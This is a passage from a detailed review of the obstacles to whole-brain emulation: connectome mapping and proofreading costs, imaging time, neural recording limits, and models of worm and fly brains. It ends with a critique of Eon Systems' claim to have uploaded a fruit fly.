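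It is too early to take the figure of 84 at face value. *RoboEM* (Schmidt, Motta et al., 2024) reported that its tracing software cost about 400 times less than manual correction on samples of mouse and human cortex. Yet two years later, *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas et al., 2026) still called proofreading the rate-limiting step, and *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky et al., 2026) called it the dominant cost. This is probably partly because large projects take years to adopt new tools, and partly because a gain on one set of clean images may not carry over to others. For the latter reason, Zanichelli and colleagues say that the PATHFINDER result still needs confirmation on different data.

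The last errors are the most expensive to correct. Huang and colleagues found that their software could deliver 90% of the value of one stage of fly proofreading for 20% of the cost. This implies that the remaining 10% of the value accounts for 80% of the cost, making it 36 times as expensive per unit. A biologist can often stop at 90%, but it is unclear whether someone building an emulation can.

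The supply of training data is a better reason for optimism. Brown and colleagues have released more than 716,000 expert proofreading decisions on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue for other groups to train software on. Every map corrected by hand adds to this supply. Google has since improved PATHFINDER by including artificial neurons in its training data.

E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method, PRISM, uses viruses to make each neuron produce a random combination of marker proteins. Researchers then expand the tissue and stain the proteins, which gives each neuron a barcode visible along its whole length. If the tracing breaks at a damaged slice, software can match the pieces on either side by their barcodes. E11 Bio calls this self-proofreading.

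The barcodes don't have to be unique. With 25 proteins, each present or absent, there are about 34 million combinations, so more than 2,000 neurons in a human brain would share each one. Confusion is most likely when two neurons with the same barcode also connect to each other. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would affect about 10 million of the brain's 80-odd billion neurons, and that many of those could be told apart by their position.

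Getting the barcodes into the neurons is much harder. One of the better viruses that researchers can inject into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of the cells in the brain. The barcode proteins also have to spread evenly from the cell body to the far end of the axon. Neurons can make these proteins only while they are alive, so a human donor would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death. Barcodes may therefore help a great deal in mapping mouse brains but much less in mapping human ones.

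### Testing the $100 million mouse

Schons's lowest cost estimate for a complete map of the mouse brain's wiring is $100 million, which depends on using PATHFINDER, protein barcodes and expansion microscopy together. He thinks the work would take about five years.

With PATHFINDER alone, mapping would still cost more than ten times Schons's figure. Dividing the Wellcome proofreading cost by 84 leaves $83–250 million, but electron microscope imaging would still cost $200–300 million, and aligning and tracing the images about $800 million. The total would be $1.1–1.35 billion, far below the original estimate.

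His own figure for PATHFINDER's speed, 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour, supports the same conclusion. If he means an hour of a proofreader's time, as the 84-fold comparison suggests, a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or roughly 740 people working full time for five years. At $10 an hour, the rate that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreading, wages would come to $74 million, leaving $26 million for everything else.

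Mapping a mouse brain for $100 million would require software whose output needs almost no human correction, as well as imaging and computing that cost a small fraction of the 2023 estimate. Expansion microscopy might make the imaging that cheap because it works with much less expensive microscopes. But no one has yet used it to trace the neurons in even one cubic millimetre of brain, and a mouse brain has a volume of 500 cubic millimetres. A few hundred million dollars seems a more reasonable guess for the first map, and even that depends on methods that researchers have tried only on small samples.

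### Extrapolating the cost per neuron

The worm connectome of 1986 cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on fish and flies cost about $100. The cost has therefore fallen 165-fold in roughly 39 years, which means that it halves every 5.3 years and falls tenfold every 17.6. A human map for $1 billion would have to cost about one cent per neuron. If the cost per neuron is now C dollars, the wait at the old rate is

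years = 39 × log(C / 0.01) / log(165)

Starting from $100, that gives 70 years, or about 2095. The table shows how much the answer depends on where the calculation starts.

| Starting point in 2025 | Cost per neuron | Years to one cent | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and flies | $100 | 70 | 2095 |
| The same, with the whole cost cut 80-fold | $1.25 | 37 | 2062 |
| The same, with only proofreading cut 80-fold | $6.20 | 49 | 2074 |
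| Mouse, proofreading alone | $1,000 | 88 | 2113 |
| The same, cut 80-fold | $12.50 | 54 | 2079 |

An 80-fold cut in the total cost would equal more than 33 years of progress at the old rate, but PATHFINDER cuts only the cost of proofreading, not of slicing or imaging. If proofreading accounts for $95 of a $100 total, an 80-fold cut reduces it to about $1.20 and leaves the other $5 unchanged. The total falls 16-fold, which equals 21 years of progress at the old rate.

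The mouse figures are more relevant to a human brain, because human neurons are also large and heavily branched. Proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per mouse neuron, ten times the total cost per neuron for a fish or fly. That adds almost 18 years and cancels more than half of the gain from PATHFINDER. The 2079 date also leaves out every other stage of the work.

Another starting point is Schons's figure of $100 billion for the first human map, which already assumes that software does nearly all the proofreading. That is $1.16 per neuron, and the cost would take about 36 years to fall to one cent, in 2061. A budget of $10 billion instead of $1 billion would make every date here almost 18 years earlier, and this one would be about 2043.

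None of these dates deserves much confidence. The trend is based on only two points, a worm that people traced by hand and a fish or fly that they traced mostly by computer, and the cost did not fall smoothly between them. Around 2018, tracing a fly neuron by hand still took about 11 hours, compared with half an hour of proofreading in recent projects. Proofreading will probably keep getting cheaper much faster than the old rate, because it is mostly a software problem and AI has improved quickly. Slicing, staining and imaging are physical work, so there is less reason to expect sudden 80-fold gains in them.

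### Microscope-years for a human brain

If proofreading becomes nearly free, the amount of imaging will determine the cost. Imaging is conveniently measured in microscope-years (one microscope running for one year).

A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels measuring 10 nanometres on each side. A 91-beam electron microscope that averages 200 million voxels a second would need about 2.5 billion seconds, or 80 years, to scan it, so 20 microscopes would need four years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so scanning one would take around 190,000 microscope-years. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain at this resolution. The four-year scan is a projection, though some accounts describe it as if it had happened.

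At LICONN's rate of a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take about 900,000 microscope-years. But the LICONN team used a standard microscope that was not built for speed. Some light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, already record voxels 56 times as fast, though not yet at a fine enough resolution to trace every neuron. Combining that speed with LICONN's resolution would cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years.

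Collins and colleagues provide a check on these figures, because they worked from microscopes that laboratories have actually built.

| Method | Basis | Cubic millimetres per year | Microscope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron, custom system of 2020 | Measured | 0.33 | 3.6 million |
| Electron, 61 beams, human cortex sample | Measured | 1.1 | 1.05 million |
| Expansion, LICONN | Measured on a tiny sample | 1.3 | 900,000 |
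| Electron, faster custom system of 2024 | Projected | 3.6 | 333,000 |
| Electron, 91 beams | Projected | 6.3 | 190,000 |
| Expansion with faster optics | Projected | 75 | 16,000 |

Every figure below 900,000 is a projection. The 190,000 figure assumes that a microscope runs at the top of its realistic range all year, and it is less than a fifth of what the multi-beam microscope in the human cortex project would have needed. A safer estimate for electron microscopy today is between 300,000 and a million microscope-years.

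A shortage of microscope time is easier to fix than missing knowledge, because a project can buy more microscopes. If the imaging takes 190,000 microscope-years, finishing in ten years would require 19,000 electron microscopes. Advanced models cost between $500,000 and $10 million each, so the total would be between $9.5 billion and $190 billion before maintenance. The faster expansion method would require 1,600 light-sheet microscopes at roughly $200,000 each, or about $320 million. This difference is the main reason to think that a map of the human brain could cost far less than $100 billion.

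Brain tissue must also be sliced before electron microscopes can image it. One automated system can cut more than 4,000 sections a day, each about a millimetre square, for a daily total of 0.16 cubic millimetres. Collins and colleagues calculate that a single machine would take 8.6 years to slice a mouse brain. A human brain would take more than 20,000 years, so a ten-year project would need about 2,000 machines, or machines with much wider blades.

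Storage is a smaller worry. Collins and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a human brain, at a fairly coarse 18 nanometres per voxel, would fill 206 exabytes (206 million terabytes) and cost about $2.3 billion to keep on hard disks at 2023 prices. Software can already compress electron microscope images up to 128-fold without much harm to the tracing. That would cut the cost to around $18 million, although imaging at 10 nanometres per voxel would produce almost six times as much data.

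The figure of 16,000 microscope-years covers only one pass over the tissue. Each pass shows only a few kinds of protein, so researchers have to wash, restain and reimage the tissue to see more. Four passes would take 64,000 microscope-years. If Schons's worry about hundreds of molecular labels proves right, expansion microscopy could lose most of its speed advantage, though electron microscopes couldn't supply those labels at all.

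## Progress in recording living brains and learning how neurons change

A wiring map doesn't provide many of the parameters a model needs, including how much input makes each neuron fire, how strong each synapse is, and how that strength changes as the brain learns. Researchers have to measure these in living tissue or infer them from dead tissue. Measuring them throughout a brain is realistic only in very small animals, so any date for a human emulation depends heavily on how well researchers can infer them from dead tissue.

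Experiments on the worm *C. elegans* show that wiring alone can be a misleading guide to how signals travel between neurons. Randi and colleagues used light to activate single neurons in the worm's head while they recorded the others, and measured signalling between 23,433 pairs of neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

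Optogenetics, the technique of controlling neurons with light, can help show which neurons drive others. If two neurons always fire together, passive recording doesn't reveal whether one drives the other or a third drives both, but activating one of them can. A fruit fly's 140,000 neurons form almost 20 billion possible pairings of a sender and a receiver, far too many to test. Only about 0.01% of those pairs, roughly 2 million, share a synapse, so researchers could test only those. This shortcut assumes that neurons without a shared synapse have little direct effect on each other, and the worm results are a reason to doubt that.

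### Four ways to record a brain

Electrodes are fine needles that pick up neurons' electrical spikes and time each one to the millisecond, but each needle damages tissue and detects only the cells beside it. In people, surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once from a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes during an operation.

For calcium imaging, researchers genetically engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium rushes into a firing cell. A microscope can then record many neurons at once. But the glow lags behind the spikes. One common version of the protein takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak brightness and 150 to fade by half, so spikes in quick succession blur together.

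Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to the voltage across a neuron's membrane, which lets researchers see single spikes. But the proteins' brightness changes by only 2–50%, compared with more than 1,000% for the best calcium signals. Detecting such small changes at high speed requires intense light, which damages the cells.

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain without surgery. Each cubic millimetre of the image combines signals from tens of thousands of neurons, and the signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall.

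| Method | Neurons recorded at once | Samples per second | Depth | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Hundreds to a few thousand | 10,000 or more | Only next to the needle | Minutes in surgery, years with some implants |
| Calcium imaging | Up to 1 million in a mouse | Usually 1–30 | Up to 0.8 mm, or 1.3 mm with slower microscopes | Hours, repeatable for months |
| Voltage imaging | About 300 in a mouse, 25,000–33,000 in a larval zebrafish | 200–400 | Shallow, except in transparent animals | Usually minutes |
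| fMRI | No single neurons | About 0.1 | Whole brain | Usually an hour, up to 200 hours per person in total |

fMRI is also a poor test of whether a model is right. The Fudan team adjusted its human-scale model to match fMRI recordings and reached correlations above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. It did so with guessed wiring and far too few synapses.

### The most that anyone has recorded

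Nobody has recorded every spike from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal. Researchers have come closest in the larval zebrafish, because its brain is small and transparent. They have recorded more than 70,000 of its roughly 100,000 neurons with calcium imaging, but only about once a second. They have also recorded a quarter to a third of the neurons in one fish with voltage imaging, at 200 samples a second. Böhm, Wang and Kawashima (2026), in *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy*, write that nobody can insert multiple electrodes into such small animals, so voltage imaging is the only practical way to record spikes from many of their neurons at once.

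The worm has far fewer neurons but is harder to record. The record of about half its neurons comes from immobilised worms. Schons puts the figure for freely moving worms at less than a third, but Zanichelli's team cites recordings of about 150 neurons, or half the total, in some 60 moving worms. The recordings lasted only minutes. In adult flies, air-filled tubes and fat obstruct the light used for recording.

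The largest recording of single neurons comes from the mouse. Demas, Manley and colleagues made it with a microscope that split each laser pulse into 30 copies, which reached different depths a few nanoseconds apart (*High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution*, 2021). The microscope could therefore scan 30 layers in the time normally needed for one. It recorded about a million neurons twice a second, to a depth of half a millimetre. Over a smaller area containing 207,030 neurons, it recorded 4.7 times a second.

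A million neurons is about 1.4% of a mouse's brain, and recording them required keeping the animal's head fixed under the microscope. *CortexCAM* (Cherkkil, Viavattine and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of four miniature microscopes for mice that are free to walk around. The set records just over 9,000 neurons across the cortex, less than a hundredth as many. Recording freely moving animals matters for emulation because a model fitted only to a restrained animal may be inaccurate for much of what the animal normally does.

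Voltage imaging in mice is improving too. *Optimized two-photon microscopy enables voltage imaging at multiple depths* (Makin, 2026) describes a system that can record two layers of the cortex simultaneously. Researchers used it to show that neurons in the deeper layer responded first when a mouse's whiskers were stimulated. Calcium signals are often too slow to reveal such a sequence.

### The gap to a human brain

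Schons estimates the data rate for a complete recording by allowing 200 samples per neuron per second:

86 billion neurons × 200 = 1.7 × 10¹³ samples per second

The record in mice is a million cells sampled about twice a second, or 2 million samples a second. A complete human recording would need about 8.6 million times that rate, and a complete mouse recording about 7,000 times. Demas and colleagues give the figure of about two samples a second per cell, as does the review *Multiregion neuronal activity* (2022). Schons gives 20, which would reduce the human gap to 860,000-fold, but Schons's own total of about a million samples a second fits the lower rate much better.

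The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every five years since the 1950s, and faster since optical methods became widely used. Data rates have grown faster. Schons puts the increase at 1,000-fold over 40 years, or a doubling every four years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate a 100-fold increase between 2008 and 2025, or a doubling every 2.6 years. The table extends both trends from 2025.

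| Growth in data rate | Complete mouse recording | Complete human recording |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold in 40 years | 2076 | 2117 |
| 100-fold in 17 years | 2058 | 2084 |

These dates are much less trustworthy than the ones for wiring maps. Researchers can slice a dead brain and image the pieces for as long as they like, but a living brain has to stay whole, and light doesn't travel far through it.

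Brain tissue scatters light, so Demas and colleagues had to increase the laser's power exponentially with depth to keep the signal equally clear. The power P needed at depth z is roughly

P(z) = P(0) × e^(z / 0.2 mm)

Imaging half a millimetre into the brain takes 12 times the power needed at the surface, one millimetre takes about 150 times, and two millimetres takes about 22,000 times. The heat would damage the brain well before the power got that high. Microscopes that use longer wavelengths can image somewhat deeper, to about 1.3 millimetres, but they are slower and heat the tissue more. A human brain is about 93 millimetres high.

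*Snapshot 3D at the speed frontier*, a 2026 review of light-field microscopy, describes whole-brain recordings in immobilised worms and larval zebrafish, which are transparent. In the mouse cortex, where light scatters, the same family of methods records only thousands of neurons. Success in transparent animals is therefore weak evidence of what can be recorded in larger brains.

The growth has also been uneven. Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* credits Demas and colleagues' microscope with a 100-fold increase in the number of neurons researchers could record at once. Four years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still put the limit at a million neurons. Because the trend depends so much on single inventions, it could speed up again or stall for decades.

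Calcium and voltage imaging normally require genetic engineering and a window in the skull, so electrodes are the only way to record single neurons in living people. *Multiregion neuronal activity* cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that advanced electrode arrays might one day record a large fraction of a rodent or primate brain. By contrast, Zanichelli's team expects that complete recordings of a human brain at this resolution will never be possible, because the brain couldn't tolerate so many implants.

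A rough calculation supports the pessimists. One proposal, called neural dust, would scatter ultrasound-powered sensors through the brain, each perhaps 50 micrometres across. A cube that size takes up 125,000 cubic micrometres, while a human brain has only about 14,000 cubic micrometres per neuron. If the sensors took up 1% of the brain, each would have to record about 900 neurons and tell them apart. Much smaller sensors would each have fewer neurons to record, but nobody has a working design for them.

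### Inferring function from structure

The proposed workaround is to predict how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules after death. Researchers would start with small animals in which they can record most neurons and stimulate them individually, then map the wiring and molecules of the same brains. They would train a model to predict each neuron's properties from its shape, synapses and proteins. If the predictions held up in animals not used for training, researchers could apply the method to a mouse and eventually a human, checking the predictions against sparse recordings.

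The best evidence that this could work comes from Holler and colleagues, who combined electrical recordings in slices of mouse cortex with electron microscopy. They found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Connectome images already show synapse size, so researchers could estimate rough strengths from a wiring map with little extra work. But they can't infer a neuron's firing threshold from synapse size, or how its synapses change with use. For those, researchers hope to use molecular labels that show which receptors and ion channels a cell has.

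Vishwanathan and colleagues also found some evidence in a complete circuit. They mapped about 3,000 neurons in a part of the zebrafish brainstem that controls eye position, then built a very simple model in which a connection's strength depended on the number of synapses. The model correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varied within each population of neurons, as measured in 20 other fish. This is encouraging, but the circuit has a simple, well-studied job, and the team also used earlier findings about which neurons excite others and which inhibit them.

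It is unclear how well such rules would transfer between species. Many of the worm's neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, so rules learned from them may not apply to mammals. Zebrafish neurons are more similar to ours. Researchers can also keep pieces of human brain alive after they are removed in neurosurgery and measure their individual cells and synapses, which would help adjust the rules for humans. But these pieces no longer receive most of their normal inputs, or the hormones and other chemicals that would reach them in an intact brain.

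Researchers have identified 461 pairings of signalling peptides and receptors in the worm alone, but sensors that can track such signals in a living brain exist for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides.

Schons calls the approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored". He thinks a series of studies, each costing tens of millions of dollars, could establish what data a mammal would require. Until someone does these studies, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. They can estimate when a human wiring map will become affordable, but they have very little basis for estimating when anyone will be able to turn one into a working model. This is probably the largest source of uncertainty in any date for human emulation.

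### What the paired datasets show so far

Testing the approach requires recording neural activity and mapping the wiring in the same animal. The two largest efforts to do both are ZAPBench, for a larval zebrafish, and MICrONS, for a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex.

The ZAPBench team recorded over 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours while it responded to nine kinds of visual scene, such as moving stripes and flashes of darkness. They then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Models tested on ZAPBench receive ten seconds of activity and have to predict the next 30 seconds, and they are scored by their average error per neuron.

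In 2025 Immer and colleagues trained a neural network directly on the video of the fish's brain. It predicted later activity better than models trained on individual neurons' signals when both received a short stretch of earlier activity, but not when both received a longer one. In a kind of scene it hadn't encountered before, it predicted the next moment better than later ones. Training it first on two other fish didn't help, although Zanichelli and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from one attempt.

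These models used no wiring data, so the results don't show whether structure can predict function. Once the fish's connectome is fully proofread, the obvious next experiment is to add it to the models and see whether their predictions improve, especially in unfamiliar situations. A large improvement would be encouraging for emulation.

The MICrONS team recorded about 75,000 neurons, 6 to 10 times a second, during fourteen 80-minute sessions over six days. The recordings total nearly 19 hours, far more than for the fish, but they cover only excitatory neurons, and many of the inputs to the sample came from unmapped parts of the brain. By January 2025 proofreaders had verified just over 500,000 connections, about a thousandth of the number of synapses that software had found. MICrONS shows that researchers can record activity and map wiring in the same mammal, but it can't show whether a complete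 wiring map would be enough to reproduce what a mammal's brain does.

### The problem of plasticity

Plasticity is harder to measure than activity because the microscopes that show synapses clearly enough can image them only once. Microscopes for living brains resolve details of about 0.5 to 1 micrometre, but a synapse is only 0.2 to 0.8 micrometres wide. At best, these microscopes can show that a synapse near the brain's surface has appeared, vanished or changed size. Nobody can follow the molecular state of every synapse in a circuit from one day to the next.

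The MICrONS team, for example, recorded the mouse's brain activity for six days but mapped its wiring only once, after it died. If a synapse grew stronger on the second day, the map shows only the result, and researchers have to guess when and why it changed.

Modellers have candidate rules for how synapses change. In the best known, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one and weakens if the order is reversed. This rule doesn't account for the effects of rapid bursts of spikes. More elaborate versions track combinations of several spikes or the flow of calcium into the cell. Short-term changes, which fade within seconds, are easier to study because researchers can measure them by stimulating one neuron and recording from its partner. Lasting changes take hours or days and involve long chains of chemical reactions.

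Recordings are also very short compared with the time over which animals learn. A mouse lives for two to three years, about a thousand times as long as the 19 hours of MICrONS recordings. Even if a model reproduced those recordings perfectly, small errors in its learning rules might not become obvious until much later.

Most modellers have avoided the problem by keeping the strengths of synapses fixed, but nobody could build a lasting emulation that way. If a few general rules govern most synapses, researchers might work them out in brain slices and small animals, and the delay could be modest. If the rules differ between many types of cell and depend on dozens of chemical signals, understanding plasticity could easily take longer than mapping the wiring.

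### Digital twins

Instead of mapping the wiring, some researchers train a neural network, often called a digital twin, to predict recorded activity. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network also received the animals' pupil position and running speed. It could predict how individual neurons would respond to films that weren't in its training data, and its artificial neurons became tuned to the angle and position of objects in a similar way to the real ones.

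The team trained a shared core on data from eight mice, then fit the model to a new mouse by retraining only the parts that handle input and output. This worked better than training a separate network for each animal. The result is more promising than the failed attempt to transfer learning between zebrafish, perhaps because the mouse model had much more data and a narrower task.

A digital twin of this kind is a simulation. Its core has no parts that correspond to particular synapses, so a researcher can't delete a synapse in the model to learn what would happen in the mouse. Its predictions are also likely to be least reliable in situations unlike its training data. An emulation should do better there if it has captured the causes of the activity, but nobody has yet built one good enough to test this.

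As a compromise, Cowley and colleagues silenced 23 types of visual neuron in male fruit flies, one type at a time, and filmed the flies' courtship. They then trained an artificial network with one unit for each type, switching off the matching unit when the data came from flies with that type silenced. The model had a 35% correlation with real neural responses, although it wasn't trained on any. Experiments that interfere with the brain can therefore give the parts of a trained network some biological meaning, but each unit still represents a whole class of neurons.

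Digital twins need a lot of data. Simeon and colleagues combined recordings from 284 worms, and their best models could predict activity for about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated that predicting nine times as far ahead would take around 8,400 worms. Recording that many worms is plausible, but no comparable source of data exists for people. A twin of a human brain would have to learn from fMRI and recordings of a few hundred neurons at a time, so it might imitate a person's responses well while revealing little about the cells that produce them.

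## Models of whole animal brains built so far

Researchers have built running models of a worm's entire nervous system and of almost all of a fruit fly's brain. Both produce some lifelike behaviour, but specialists don't accept either as an emulation. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models on ten features, none did well on all ten, and some features were missing from every model. To judge a claim to have uploaded an animal, a forecaster therefore needs to know what the modellers copied, what they assumed and how they tested the result.

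### The worm

The BAAIWorm model of *C. elegans*, which Lei Ma's team at Peking University published in December 2024, is one of the most detailed models so far. According to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, it includes all 302 neurons, each divided into several compartments. The team copied the wiring from the connectome, then adjusted the connections' strengths and delays until the simulated neurons had electrical properties like those measured in real worms.

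The simulated body has 96 muscles and moves through a simulated fluid. The worm senses the concentration of food around it, its neurons respond, its muscles contract, and the movement changes what it senses next. It crawls in a realistic zigzag. OpenWorm, an older open-source project, had also simulated a crawling worm, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals passed only from the neurons to the body.

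Ma's team also altered some of the model's connections and found that its movement changed, so the model's behaviour depends on its wiring. In modWorm, another model built on the complete connectome, the developer removed simulated neurons to infer which circuits control movement (*Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*). Both results are only predictions about real worms until someone makes the same changes in living ones.

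Scientists have had the worm's connectome since 1986, but it doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs, which is very hard to measure. To record a neuron's electrical currents directly, a researcher has to cut through the worm's tough outer layer and attach an electrode to the cell. This works only for one or a few cells at a time in a worm that can't move. Researchers have recorded only a small subset of the worm's ion channels this way, so the OpenWorm team had to estimate many values from similar channels in other species.

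Even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses, so activity recorded in one worm may not fit the 1986 map, which combines data from several worms. The map has about 5,000 chemical synapses, and modellers have very few measurements for setting their strengths.

Zanichelli and colleagues also blame how researchers organised the work. Different groups recorded, stimulated, mapped and modelled the worm, and no organisation dedicated to the worm has combined all these steps. The tools were also immature, because researchers first used light to control worm neurons in 2005. If Zanichelli and colleagues are right, part of the forty-year delay came from a lack of money and coordination, and a well-funded project could make up some of that time fairly quickly.

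### A fly brain made of simple neurons

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used much simpler neurons and hardly adjusted them. They modelled about 127,400 neurons from the map of a female fly's brain, just enough to meet Zanichelli's 90% threshold for a whole-brain model. They took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from the map. They worked out whether each neuron excites or inhibits its partners from its chemical transmitter, which software had predicted from the brain images. They assumed the neurons were otherwise identical.

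Each model neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. Its voltage v rests at −52 millivolts, rises or falls with incoming signals, and leaks back towards rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Two equations describe what happens between spikes:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here g is the input from other neurons. When an upstream neuron fires, g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two cells, up if the synapse is excitatory and down if it is inhibitory. The size of this jump per synapse is the model's only free parameter. The team took the other values from earlier recordings and models.

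The input, g, fades much faster than the voltage can respond, so a single spike raises the voltage by only about 16% of the jump in g. A resting neuron is 7 millivolts below its threshold, so by these equations one spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses at once to make it fire. Most neurons therefore need many inputs within a short time.

No neurons in the model fire until the researchers activate some of them. In the feeding tests, they activated the neurons that taste sugar. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every run. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it responded in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the real wiring.

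The team then compared the model with living flies, activating or silencing particular types of neuron with light.

| What the model had to predict | Correct |
|---|---|
| Whether ten cell types known to respond to sugar would do so | 10 of 10 |
| Whether activating each of those types would extend the proboscis | 8 of 10 |
| Whether feeding on sugar depends on five types known to be necessary | 3 of 5 |
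| Which of 106 cell types extend the proboscis when activated | 101 of 106 |
| Whether silencing each of 11 types reduces the response to water | 9 of 11 |

Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding the 106-type screen. It was easy to score well on the screen because only 14 of the 106 types extended the proboscis, so predicting that none would do so would have been right 87% of the time. The model's positive predictions are a fairer measure. Ten of the 11 types it picked out extended the proboscis, whereas a random choice of 11 would have included one or two that did.

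Earlier work suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low salt, but the model predicted that they suppress feeding, except when the sugar is strong. Experiments confirmed both predictions. In the grooming tests, the model identified the neurons already known to make a fly clean its antennae. It also correctly predicted that one group of touch neurons would barely activate a key grooming neuron, despite having 78 synapses onto it.

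The model wrongly predicted that activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom would not extend the proboscis. Phantom probably works by silencing another inhibitory cell, which releases the neurons that drive feeding. That can't happen in the model, because the second cell is already silent. The model also failed on a cell type that seems to act through neuropeptides, which it omits along with the shapes of neurons, gap junctions, hunger and other internal states, and all learning.

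Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate, and they tested two short pathways from sensation to movement. The results are good evidence that wiring largely determines how such pathways work, but much weaker evidence about memory, changing moods or whole-brain activity.

### The "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup where Shiu is now head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself, then eats, while a model brain flickers beside it. On 8 March chief executive Andregg (2026) called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. The posts drew millions of views.

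Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the team had built the fly from existing parts. The brain was Shiu's 2024 model. A separate model of the fly's visual system supplied activity for the visual neurons. The body was NeuroMechFly, a simulation with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. NeuroMechFly came with controllers trained to imitate how flies walk.

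Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the virtual world to the brain model's sensory neurons, calculates the response, and uses a few output neurons to direct the body. Two steer, one sets the forward speed, others trigger grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from its brain to its body. The team set by hand how strongly each output affects movement. The team described the visual signals as "somewhat decorative" because they hardly affect what the virtual fly does.

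The brain model therefore influences when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but the controllers determine how its legs move. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. This is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but it means that the walking, the most lifelike part of the video, is not evidence about the brain model. Eon was also not the first to link a fly's connectome to a virtual body. A month earlier, Jin, Zhu and colleagues had used the connectome to control a simulated fly in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026).

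Eon's technical post doesn't explain the 91%. The figure almost certainly comes from the 164 predictions in Shiu's 2024 paper, which compare neurons in a brain model without a body to those in real flies. Eon's first announcement, reproduced by Human Progress, gave 95% for the earlier model, a figure that matches the score on the 106-type screen alone. Neither figure measures how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

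Hayworth, the brain-scanning researcher, said on X that the video was misleading. He argued that neuroscientists still lack data on the electrical and molecular behaviour of each type of neuron and synapse in the fly, and that collecting it will probably take many years, possibly decades. He thinks human uploading is "many decades, perhaps centuries" away. Hayworth has no obvious motive to make the technology sound distant, since he has long argued for preserving brains so that people can be uploaded in future.

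The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a virtual body can hide a brain model's errors. If the body has built-in controllers for walking and grooming, they can turn even noisy or badly timed signals into normal-looking steps. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at each moment. The foundation wants modellers to check whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly isn't performing a task.

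Andregg stood by the claim when The Verge put such criticisms to him for *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). He conceded that the fly "isn't a perfect replica" but said that uploading comes in levels, and he compared Eon's fly to a minimum viable product, the first basic version a company sells. But by that standard, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload, since Eon added a body to it without making the brain any more faithful.

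The episode also shows why forecasting questions need to define success, because someone may well announce the first human emulation years before most neuroscientists would accept it as one.

### A mouse within two years

Eon's next goal is to emulate a whole mouse brain by around early 2028. That looks extremely unlikely if the model has to use a real mouse's wiring. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect mapping that wiring alone to take another 10 to 15 years, and Hayworth expects a decade or more.

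Imaging a mouse brain would take 80 microscope-years on the fastest electron microscopes, so Eon would need 40 of them running for the entire two years. Expansion microscopy with faster optics might need only seven microscope-years, but it is unproven at that scale. With either method, Eon would also have to correct the map and measure how the neurons behave.

Eon could meet the deadline much more easily by inferring most of the wiring, as the Blue Brain Project did for its 70 million neurons. If the company announces a mouse brain model in 2028, it will probably have inferred the wiring this way, and forecasters would learn very little from the model about when a human emulation will arrive.

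### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington team posted a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body and made the body walk like a fly.

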